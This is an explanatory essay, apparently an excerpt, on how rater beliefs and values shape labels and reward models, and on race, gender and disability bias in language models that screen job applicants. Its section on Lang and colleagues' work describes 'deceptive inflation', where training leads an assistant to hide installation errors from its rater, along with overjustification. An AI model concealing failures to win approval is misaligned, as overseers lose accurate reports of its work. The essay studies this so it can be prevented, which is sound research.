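A forum could ask raters whether a comment breaks its rules. Or it could ask only whether the comment contains obscene language, a threat or an attack on someone's race or religion, and let software apply the rules. Logically, both methods should remove the same comments.

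Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that raters who report an item's features and raters who judge whether it breaks a rule produce different labels. The researchers wrote rules for clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and forum comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. The pet rule, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments. Twenty raters per item said which of the three features it had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater chose any. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

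Raters who knew they were applying a rule were more lenient. On average, the share who found a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points lower for clothes and comments. These raters were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. The two methods gave significantly different results on 38% of the meal photos, and on 63% of those that raters found contentious.

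Context might explain the gap, since an outfit that is revealing for an office may not be revealing for a party. So the researchers told a third group of raters about the setting but not the rule, and a significant gap remained. In a smaller check, it made no significant difference whether raters were asked about the violation before or after the features.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against the judgments of people who had read the rule. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations, because their training data contained more violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

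Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters see a wrong description as a harmless mistake but a wrong accusation as possibly harmful to someone. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog is aggressive. If both errors are equally bad, the rater should say yes if the chance is above 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the rater should say yes only if it is above 67%. A rater with the same belief would then answer "aggressive" when describing the dog and "no violation" when judging whether it breaks a rule.

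On this account, asking raters only for facts replaces their threshold for punishing someone with their threshold for describing something, so the labels still reflect their values. But the researchers didn't ask how confident raters were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Raters may instead have taken "aggressive" to mean something more extreme when a dog could lose its home.

### What a reward model assumes about raters

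Chatbot raters usually compare two answers instead of applying a rule, and a reward model learns scores that predict which answer they pick. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's pick. A probability of 88% gives a penalty of 0.13 and barely changes the scores, while a probability of 12% gives a penalty of 2.13 and changes them much more.

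After many comparisons, the scores settle where they best match how often raters prefer each answer. If 73% of raters prefer answer A to B, and 73% prefer B to C, A will score 1 point higher than B and 2 points higher than C. The model will then predict that 88% prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

The method assumes that all raters share one set of values, that they know everything relevant about both answers, and that their choices otherwise vary only at random. If these assumptions hold, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every outcome up to a constant that doesn't affect any decision. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from someone's actions, leaves one number per state undetermined, but comparing complete outcomes avoids that problem.

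Real raters have different preferences. If 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the model scores A 0.41 higher than B, just as it would if every rater slightly preferred A and often wavered. Raters also miss things, so they may reward an answer they would reject if they knew more.

### How a hidden error can win

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did. The rater considers what might have happened, gives each possibility a probability, and chooses by the average value:

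P(rater prefers log 1) = σ(V₁ − V₂), where V = Σ P(events | log) × value of those events

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA, and the rater reads only the log. Suppose the drivers are worth 1 to the rater, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed installation subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts a further 1.

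If CUDA fails and the failure appears in the log, the result is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater knows this. If the assistant hides the failure, the result is worth −5, but only the drivers appear in the log. The rater then thinks two explanations are equally likely: the assistant stopped after the drivers, which would be worth 1, or it hid a failure. The average of the two values is −2, so the rater prefers the hidden failure to the reported one 88% of the time. A rater who knew what had happened would prefer it only 27% of the time.

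If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's options have these average values:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training would teach the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. Hiding errors looks better to the rater than the best behaviour does, and it makes the rater overestimate the assistant's work more. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive.

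A more suspicious rater would prevent this. The assistant no longer gains by hiding errors once the rater thinks there is more than an 83% chance that such a log conceals a failure. But too much suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure would value stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and reporting any error is worth only −2.5 on average, but the rater would prefer it because the log shows that the assistant hid nothing. Training would therefore favour attempting an installation that will probably fail.

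In *overjustification*, the assistant gives up true value to stop the rater from underestimating how well it did. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if no behaviour both is best and looks best to the rater, training will lead to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what the assistant does fully determines what the rater sees.

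The rater's values are fine in these examples, and their beliefs may also have been accurate at the start. If half of such logs concealed a failure before training, 50% was a sensible estimate. Once the assistant has learned to hide every error, all such logs conceal a failure, and a rater who hasn't noticed the change will keep rewarding the concealment.

### When developers know what the rater believes

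Lang and colleagues also found that developers can sometimes recover a rater's values if they know the rater's beliefs. In another example, an assistant installs Python and may then try to install an add-on called NumPy, which leaves no message when it installs successfully. Suppose the rater takes silence to mean a 90% chance that NumPy works and a 10% chance that the assistant never tried. If the rater's comparisons show that a silent log is worth 4.5 more to them than Python alone, a working NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. Developers can find the value of Python alone by having the rater compare two reported NumPy failures, one with Python installed and one without.

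The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant switched off error reports. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of those two cases. The rater would make the same choices if they loved successes with error reports switched off and hated the others. A system trained on those values might hide errors, even though the developers were right about the rater's beliefs.

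More generally, two sets of values produce the same choices if the difference between them, averaged over the rater's beliefs, is the same for every log. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the differences that the choices can't reveal. More comparisons of the same logs won't reduce it, so developers would have to show the rater something new or make further assumptions.

In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, using the rater's known beliefs led to the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The method failed in the CUDA case with the even odds described above, where the assistant still hid errors.

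When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the results for inverse reinforcement learning, where a tiny error about the demonstrator can lead to a completely wrong reward. But inferring values this way requires a list of everything that might have happened, with the probability the rater gives to each possibility, and nobody could write that list for a complicated task.

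### Modelling what raters notice

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing a rater's beliefs more simply, as a list of the features the rater thinks an output has. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If developers know that these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can reward grasping instead of placing the hand in front of the ball.

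Code reviews show what such a model could recover. Suppose a rater values working code at 5 and a security vulnerability at −8, but misses a vulnerability in one program and gives the program a 5. An ordinary reward model would learn that the program is fine. Developers who know about the oversight would avoid that mistake, but they still couldn't tell from the score how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, or even whether the rater dislikes them at all.

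Now suppose the rater spots an obvious vulnerability in a different program and gives it a −3. From the difference of 8, the developers can infer how bad the rater considers vulnerabilities and correct the first program's score to −3. So raters don't have to catch every flaw, as long as the features they notice vary enough between programs and the developers know what they noticed.

That knowledge is hard to get. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model to represent a program's real features, and prompting the same model to think "like a typical human evaluator" to represent what the rater sees. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing how it represents the program internally.

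The proposal also needs a model that reliably notices flaws people miss. Developers could then get the facts from the model and ask people only how much each flaw matters.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some raters may answer without having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, criticise developers for working on how to combine raters' preferences without checking whether the raters' answers express any. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently when asked again.

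Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers out of 100, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to problems such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view.

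In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave a score of 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

These inconsistencies are hard to explain as differences in values, since each rater disagrees with themselves. The explanations for the 44 PRISM cases are less certain, because the researchers selected those cases for their inconsistency and classified them partly by subject, assuming that nobody has a stable preference about a routine greeting.

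Less consistent raters in PluriHarms also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that unstable answers make the labels too permissive. A simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly remove lenient raters rather than careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

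### Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

Developers have often treated disagreement between raters as error and kept only the majority's answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that this erases legitimate differences. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two chatbot preference datasets, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit a representative range of raters and publish each person's answers.

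However, their definition of error covers only carelessness, misunderstood instructions and technical problems. A rater who carefully reads two answers and picks the false one, believing it to be true, has made none of these errors. So the remaining three-quarters may include many false beliefs as well as differences in values.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its method discards logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats other variation, such as whether the worse of two answers is "normal" or "bad", as subjective. But false beliefs can be consistent, as when Officer 2 underestimates every B applicant by ten points.

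In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) try to find the values behind raters' disagreements. They group labels by the written reasons that come with them, by a standard list of human values, or by raters' demographics, and train a model to make a separate prediction for each group. One test used 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people. Grouping by demographics raised a standard measure of accuracy to 0.76, from 0.66 with training on majority labels. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions also came closer to minority opinions.

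This is good evidence that much of the disagreement isn't random, but it doesn't show that values cause it. People of different ages or backgrounds may also have different beliefs about what is dangerous, just as Indian and American employers had different beliefs about American workers' maths scores. Parappan and Henao describe demographics as a stand-in for cultural perspectives, not a direct measure of values.

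Written reasons are more informative, but they too can mix beliefs and values. "This advice could hurt someone" contains both a prediction and a concern for safety. Written reasons can also make a model look better than it is, because the method groups each label using the reason given for it, and that reason may contain clues to the answer the model is supposed to predict.

### What repeated questions can show

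Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what developers can learn from the votes alone. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. Every rater might be wavering, half might firmly prefer each answer, or nobody might have a preference and the form might force them to pick one. If each person votes once and anonymously, all three situations produce the same data. Asking the same person again and adding a "no preference" option would distinguish them:

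| What is behind the even split | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with their earlier answer | Raters who choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They prove that the gap between the first two percentages measures how much of the disagreement is stable. Twice the gap is the variance in raters' average answers, with the two possible answers scored +1 and −1. With two firm camps, the gap is 50 points and the variance is 1, the highest possible. The proof assumes that raters answer independently each time, so a rater who remembers and repeats an earlier guess would seem to have a firm preference.

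Each situation calls for a different response. Developers could average out wavering, give each camp the kind of answer it prefers, and ask for more information when people have no preference. In simulations, a program that saw only single votes chose between these responses little better than chance, while one that also had repeated votes and a "no preference" option chose reliably. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data that fitted their assumptions.

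Raters on one side of a disagreement could keep giving the same answer because they share a false belief. Repeating the question therefore can't show whether a stable disagreement reflects a difference in values, and Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that every stable disagreement does.

### Questions that separate beliefs from values

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a herbal tea will cure their kidney infection. One answer warmly recommends the tea, and the other bluntly says that it won't work and that they should see a doctor. Three raters pick the warm answer for different reasons. If they answer honestly and trust the evidence, a few extra questions could tell them apart:

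| Why the rater picked the warm answer | Does the tea work? | Choice when asked again | Choice after reading medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares more about warmth than accuracy | No | Warm | Warm |
| Believes the tea works | Yes | Warm | Blunt |
| Has no preference | Yes or no | Either | Either |

The training data for an ordinary reward model would contain three identical votes for the warm answer. Asking raters whether the tea works, or showing them the evidence before they choose, would identify the mistaken rater, and the developers could then use that rater's corrected choice. They would still have to decide whether to follow the rater who values warmth over accuracy.

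It also helps to ask raters for their reasons, especially with separate questions about what they think is true and what they think matters. "It's kinder" points to a value, while "it gives a cure" points to a belief that developers can check. But people may invent reasons after they choose, so it is more convincing when a rater changes their choice after seeing evidence than when they explain it.

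Asking raters extra questions can affect their answers. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant effect of question order with their simple rules, but they cite a study in which jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime. Developers could check for this effect by giving the extra questions to a random half of the raters.

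A less intrusive approach is to watch how raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared answers. Raters who reread parts of the text tended to agree with others, while longer, more roundabout reading paths were associated with disagreement. This may help identify uncertain raters, but someone can read a false claim carefully and still believe it.

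All of this costs money, but developers don't need to do it for every comparison. Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating questions for a small sample, and Ghafouri and colleagues think even a few repeated items would be informative. Evidence is harder to supply when raters are judging work that nobody available can check. Developers can still ask these raters what they believe, but can't tell them whether they are right.

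## Language models that screen job applicants

Raters' choices help shape the language models that some employers now use to screen job applications. Testing such a model for discrimination is easier than testing a recruiter, because researchers can run it on the same application thousands of times and change only the applicant's gender. They can also remove parts of the application to vary how much information the model gets, as economists have done with employers.

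### Cutting résumés short

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination in language models. The researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed everything that revealed gender, and made three versions of each, labelled male, labelled female and unlabelled. Ten models, including GPT-4o, scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé by score. All ten models ranked the female version above the male one on average, and for seven of them the gap was statistically significant in at least one industry. When the researchers compared scores instead of ranks, no model's gap was significant, perhaps because scores vary much more.

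To find the cause, they kept a random 10%, 40% or 60% of each résumé and fitted this equation to the gap between the male and female versions:

gap = α + β × log(number of words left)

If a model uses gender to infer information it hasn't been given, the gap should change as it is given more of the résumé, and β should differ from zero. The researchers interpreted a gap that stayed the same at every length as taste. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern. The exceptions were Claude-3-Sonnet, which favoured women more when given less text, and Llama3-8b, which favoured them less when given less text.

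But a longer résumé reduces guesswork only if the extra text covers what the model was guessing about. *JobFair* gives the example of university degrees, which more women than men hold in the European Union. Suppose a model adds 2 points for a degree, and responds as if 60% of women and 50% of men have one. When a résumé doesn't mention education, women get 1.2 points for it on average and men get 1.0, a gap of 0.2. If only a random tenth of the résumé is left, the degree will be missing nine times out of ten, so the average gap will be 0.18. The table compares this with three other reasons for a gap of 0.2:

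| Why the model scores women higher | 10% of résumé | 40% | 60% | Whole résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects more women to have degrees | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Expects women to be more reliable, which résumés don't show | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prefers women | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Learned in training to favour women | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A constant gap is evidence against the first explanation, but it can't distinguish between the other three, and one of those is a belief.

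Failing to find a change is also weak evidence that there was none. Because the researchers ran about 100 tests, they required a p-value below 0.0005 for each. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also made a finding of taste more likely, because the researchers inferred taste whenever a test detected no change.

For the two exceptions, the regression measures taste at the wrong résumé length. It uses α, the predicted gap when the logarithm is zero, which means a résumé of one word. Taste should be the gap that remains when there is plenty of information, as with employers who see many test scores. For Claude-3-Sonnet, α is 0.55 ranks and β is −0.066, so with natural logarithms the predicted gap for a 600-word résumé is only 0.13 ranks.

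The method can detect some changes. When the researchers varied whether applicants lived near the job or had worked in the past year, GPT-4o's response clearly depended on résumé length. Its gender gap therefore probably does stay constant across résumé lengths, though the cause remains unclear.

### Before and after post-training

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found a similar pattern in applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. They altered the applications to suggest a different race or gender, and the models rated women and non-white candidates slightly higher. The researchers suspected that post-training caused this. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and developers use it to train the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They also use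 it to correct biases.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this idea in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* by comparing models before and after post-training. They covered 177 occupations that account for nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictional candidates with randomly drawn education, experience, grades and skills. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between the résumés of two different candidates.

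The researchers fitted a formula in which each characteristic adds a weight to the log odds of choosing a candidate. In the 20 post-trained models, the weight was 0.119 for being female, 0.079 for being Black and −0.066 for being disabled. If two candidates are otherwise equal, a weight of 0.119 means the model picks the woman about 53 times out of 100. The study compares the effect of being female to that of an extra year of education, which may make it sound larger than it is, because the models gave education little weight. The effect of being female is also smaller than that of three months of work experience.

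For a human benchmark, the study used a review of 169 experiments in which researchers had sent employers matched applications:

| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more |
| Black compared with white candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The comparison is rough because the human experiments counted employers' replies, while the models had to choose between two candidates whose résumés stated race and disability outright.

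Ten pairs of models let the researchers compare the same design before and after post-training. The last two columns below divide each weight by the weight of a year's work experience:

| | Weight before | Weight after | Equivalent experience before | Equivalent experience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
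| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Post-training increased the advantages of female and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty. But it also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random, and making choices less random increases all the weights together. Relative to the weight of work experience, the advantages of female and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank. The directions of these changes are the same relative to any of the other qualifications.

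Post-training increased the effect of race, gender and disability on who gets chosen, which is what affects applicants. The increase is much weaker evidence that post-training gave the models new attitudes, since the pre-trained models already leaned the same way. Post-training also has several parts, and comparing the models only before and after the whole process can't show which part was responsible.

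### Tests for statistical discrimination

Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked for signs that models use a candidate's group to fill in missing information. They first checked whether the same qualification counts for more in one group than in another. In the post-trained models, one standard deviation more skill added 0.19 to the log odds for a white man without a disability. It added a further 0.13 for women, 0.12 for Black candidates and 0.14 for disabled candidates. Human employers sometimes do this too. If they think a group faces higher hurdles, they may take the same credential as a sign of greater ability.

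The second check used candidates with no work experience, whose résumés left out the work section, the only place that described skills. For these candidates, the female advantage fell from 0.136 to 0.096 and the disability penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121. The Black advantage also fell, though that could be due to chance. The models responded as if women and disabled people were likely to be less skilled when their résumés gave no evidence of skill.

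Post-training strengthened both patterns, and disabled candidates gained least. Among candidates with average qualifications, post-training increased the credit given for the same résumé by 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, likewise found that a model discriminated little against minority groups on average but weighted signs of productivity differently for different groups. An audit that compares only average hiring rates would miss these differences in weighting.

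These patterns fit statistical discrimination, but a learned norm could also produce them. A model trained to support *qualified* women would favour women more when the résumé showed strong skills than when it showed none.

The study doesn't show whether the models' apparent inferences are accurate for real applicants. They can't be accurate within the experiment, because all eight versions of a candidate had the same skills, whether or not the résumé showed them. Checking their accuracy for real applicants would require records of how well people with similar résumés did their jobs, just as distinguishing officer 2 from officer 3 requires repayment records.

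### Looking at the training data and inside the model

To find out why disabled candidates fared worse, Wang, Shen and Thaler examined Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. They used a language model to classify 110,295 examples from the safety part of Olmo-3's post-training data, and people who checked samples agreed with at least 98% of the labels. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger in text that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

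At each layer of the model, they also measured how far changing a candidate's group pushed the internal signals towards choosing that candidate, and compared the results before and after post-training. By the final layer, post-training had moved the signals in favour of women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440), and slightly against disabled candidates (−0.083).

The training data are a plausible cause, but the evidence is a correlation among three groups in one model family. Training a version of Olmo-3 on more text about disability would be a better test. The internal measurements are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the signals at the final layer largely determine which candidate the model picks. The measurements confirm where the difference appears, but not whether it comes from a preference, a belief or a rule.

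### Names and dialect

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found that models do not consistently favor people they have learned are Black. If post-training had given models a general preference for Black applicants, it should appear however a model learns that someone is Black. The study asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about people and texts, a task researchers increasingly give to models instead of paying human raters.

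In one experiment, the models read short biographies that differed only in the person's first name. All 19 models were more likely to call someone hireable if the name was typically Black, by 3 percentage points on average. The advantage for typically Arab names was about 8 points. But 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call people with typically Black names self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points.

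In the other experiment, the same text appeared in Standard American English or in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. This time all 19 models were less likely to call the AAVE writer hireable, by an average of 31 points. The gaps were larger when the models judged whether the writer sounded professional (77 points) or educated (69 points).

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors look for most often (lower ratings for Black names) and left other biases largely alone. This is a hypothesis, because the study didn't test models before post-training, but it fits the changes in Wang, Shen and Thaler's matched pairs.

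The dialect results may not be about race, because the models may mark down any departure from standard grammar. A comparison with a non-standard dialect associated with white speakers would help to settle this. Either way, applicants who write in AAVE are at a disadvantage, and an employer who audited the model only with names would conclude that it favours Black applicants. However, the questions about hireability and education used only 15 pairs of texts.

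### Biases that models form on the job

A model can also start treating groups differently because of what happens while it is hiring. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy attracts one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each hire, the player learns whether the applicant succeeded and earns a point if so. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job.

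The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them. Their index is 2 if each group gets only one type of job, 1 if each is split evenly between two, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all four. Hiring at random gives about 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out exactly even. Human players averaged 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older ones, even though they usually do better on standard tests of bias.

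The groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so the models were mostly not drawing on stereotypes from their training data. A simple calculation shows how segregation could arise from experience. Suppose a player estimates a group's chance of success in a job as

(successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

The player's estimated success rate for every group starts at 50%. If the player first hires a Tufa doctor who succeeds, the estimate for Tufa doctors rises to 67%, so the player hires another. After ten Tufa doctors, nine of whom succeed, the estimate is 83%. The estimates for the other groups are still 50% because the player has never hired from them. Selective labels have the same effect in lending, but here the model's own choices produce them.

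If only 10% of hires succeeded, the first Tufa doctor would probably fail, the estimate would drop to 33%, and the player would try another group. Wu and colleagues did find less segregation when they lowered the success rate to 10%, but only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first fell below the level of random hiring. When GPT-4o faced more realistic success rates, which differed between jobs, its index rose again, to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

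In the original game, segregation doesn't lower the score, because any way of hiring earns about 36 points on average. The researchers changed this by adding a bonus for variety, worth 1 point for the first hire from a group into a type of job, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. All the models except Google's Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, and more evenly than humans did when offered the same bonus. Asking the models to be fair had much less effect than the bonus did.

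This fits a model that pursues points and doesn't favor any group. However, the instructions also said that the mayor would pay more for variety, so the models may partly have been following the mayor's apparent preference. If groups do differ in their chances of success, for example because of unequal education, a bonus for variety can reduce the number of successful hires.

Adding more personal information also helped. In a version about finding cities for refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, although neither seems relevant to settling in a city. This is another problem for the reasoning in *JobFair*. A gap between groups can shrink when a model is given more text, even uninformative text, perhaps just because the model has something else to respond to.

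### Whether a model has tastes

A model that screens applicants has no income to give up, so Becker's measure of taste doesn't apply to it directly. Saying that being female is worth 3.8 months of work experience to the model only summarises how its choices trade off an applicant's sex against experience.

Economists' *as if* descriptions of people, such as Hull's account of biased judges, are summaries of the same kind. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) applies this approach to a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network's loss function sets the penalty for each kind of error and plays the role of its values. Engineers choose the loss function, so the analyst doesn't have to infer it.

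The network gives each X-ray a score a, between 0 and 1. If the patient has pneumonia, the penalty is −β log(a), and otherwise it is −(1 − β) log(1 − a). With β = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally, and a network that puts the chance of pneumonia at γ does best to report γ. With any other weight, the best score is

a = βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ))

Engineers often set β at about 0.99 because pneumonia is rare and missing it is dangerous. An X-ray with a 2% chance of showing pneumonia should then get a score of 67%. Running the formula backwards recovers the 2%, which separates what the network has learned from the effect of the penalties on its score.

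This works only if the network's scores suit its penalties. Caplin and colleagues check whether replacing every instance of one score with another would lower the total penalty. If no replacement would, the network behaves as if it had correctly updated beliefs and chose its scores to minimise the expected penalty. The network came very close to passing this test across 112,120 X-rays and several values of β.

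The method requires known penalties, so it doesn't infer both values and beliefs from predictions. Suppose we didn't know the penalties, and found that 2% of the X-rays with a score of 67% showed pneumonia. The network might estimate the risk accurately but weigh missed cases much more heavily than false alarms. Or it might weigh both errors equally and greatly overestimate the risk. These two explanations correspond to officers 1 and 2, and here the engineers' records show which is correct.

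Even when the penalties are known, a network's values and beliefs aren't independent. In *Modeling Machine Learning* (2025), Caplin and colleagues trained the same network with different penalties and found that the penalties changed what it learned, not just how it reported it. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues showed that it can be better to leave the human's priorities out of training. They trained one network to treat a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and trained another with equal penalties and adjusted its scores afterwards. The second network did better at every stage of training, even when they judged both by the 99-to-1 standard.

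Their explanation is that unequal penalties weaken the incentive to learn. With β = 0.99, a 50% chance should produce a score of 99%, and an 80% chance a score of 99.7%, so the network gains little from learning to tell the two apart. Using unequal penalties to make a screening model reflect an employer's priorities could likewise make it worse at judging applicants.

Language models are harder to study because nobody sets a penalty for each hiring mistake. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for probabilities, as Bohren and colleagues did with employers, but the tasks were medical diagnoses. In one conversation a model stated how likely a patient was to have a condition, and in another it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then looked for the penalty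 for each type of error that would best explain the model's choices, given its stated probabilities.

The fitted costs correctly predicted 61% to 82% of the choices, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models what costs they were using, the answers predicted only 24% to 60%. So a model's choices can be fairly consistent with some set of values, but asking the model is an unreliable way to learn those values.

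The effect of correcting a belief was harder to isolate than it is with officer 2. When the researchers put the true probability in the prompt, the models' choices became more consistent, but the costs that explained those choices also changed. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. A prediction that changed only the beliefs didn't match the correction's actual benefit, while one that also let the costs change was much closer. So if a hiring model changes its choices after it is given accurate information about a group, that isn't enough to show that a false belief caused its earlier choices.

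We can at least check whether a model's stated probabilities are connected to its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes that as the stated probability of an event rises, the model should move towards actions that have better results if the event happens. If a hiring model keeps choosing a man over a woman when it rates them as equally likely to succeed, we would have a reason to look for an explanation other than its beliefs.

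Researchers can also change a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a loan officer. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a pattern in this activity that tracks a candidate's expertise, and finds that strengthening or weakening the pattern changes whom the models hire. This is some of the best evidence that a model has something like a belief about competence that affects its decisions. The study also finds that the internal signals influencing hiring can differ between demographic groups even when the hiring decisions don't directly show a difference.

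"Taste" and "belief" are therefore reasonable descriptions of how a model responds to one kind of prompt and can help predict its next choice, but they are less reliable when the prompt changes. A model's "taste" for Black applicants can reverse when they write in AAVE, and the penalty it places on deferring can change when someone supplies a probability. Neither is stable enough for an employer to predict how the model will treat the next applicant. The employer would have to test the model with the same instructions and kinds of application that it will be given in use.
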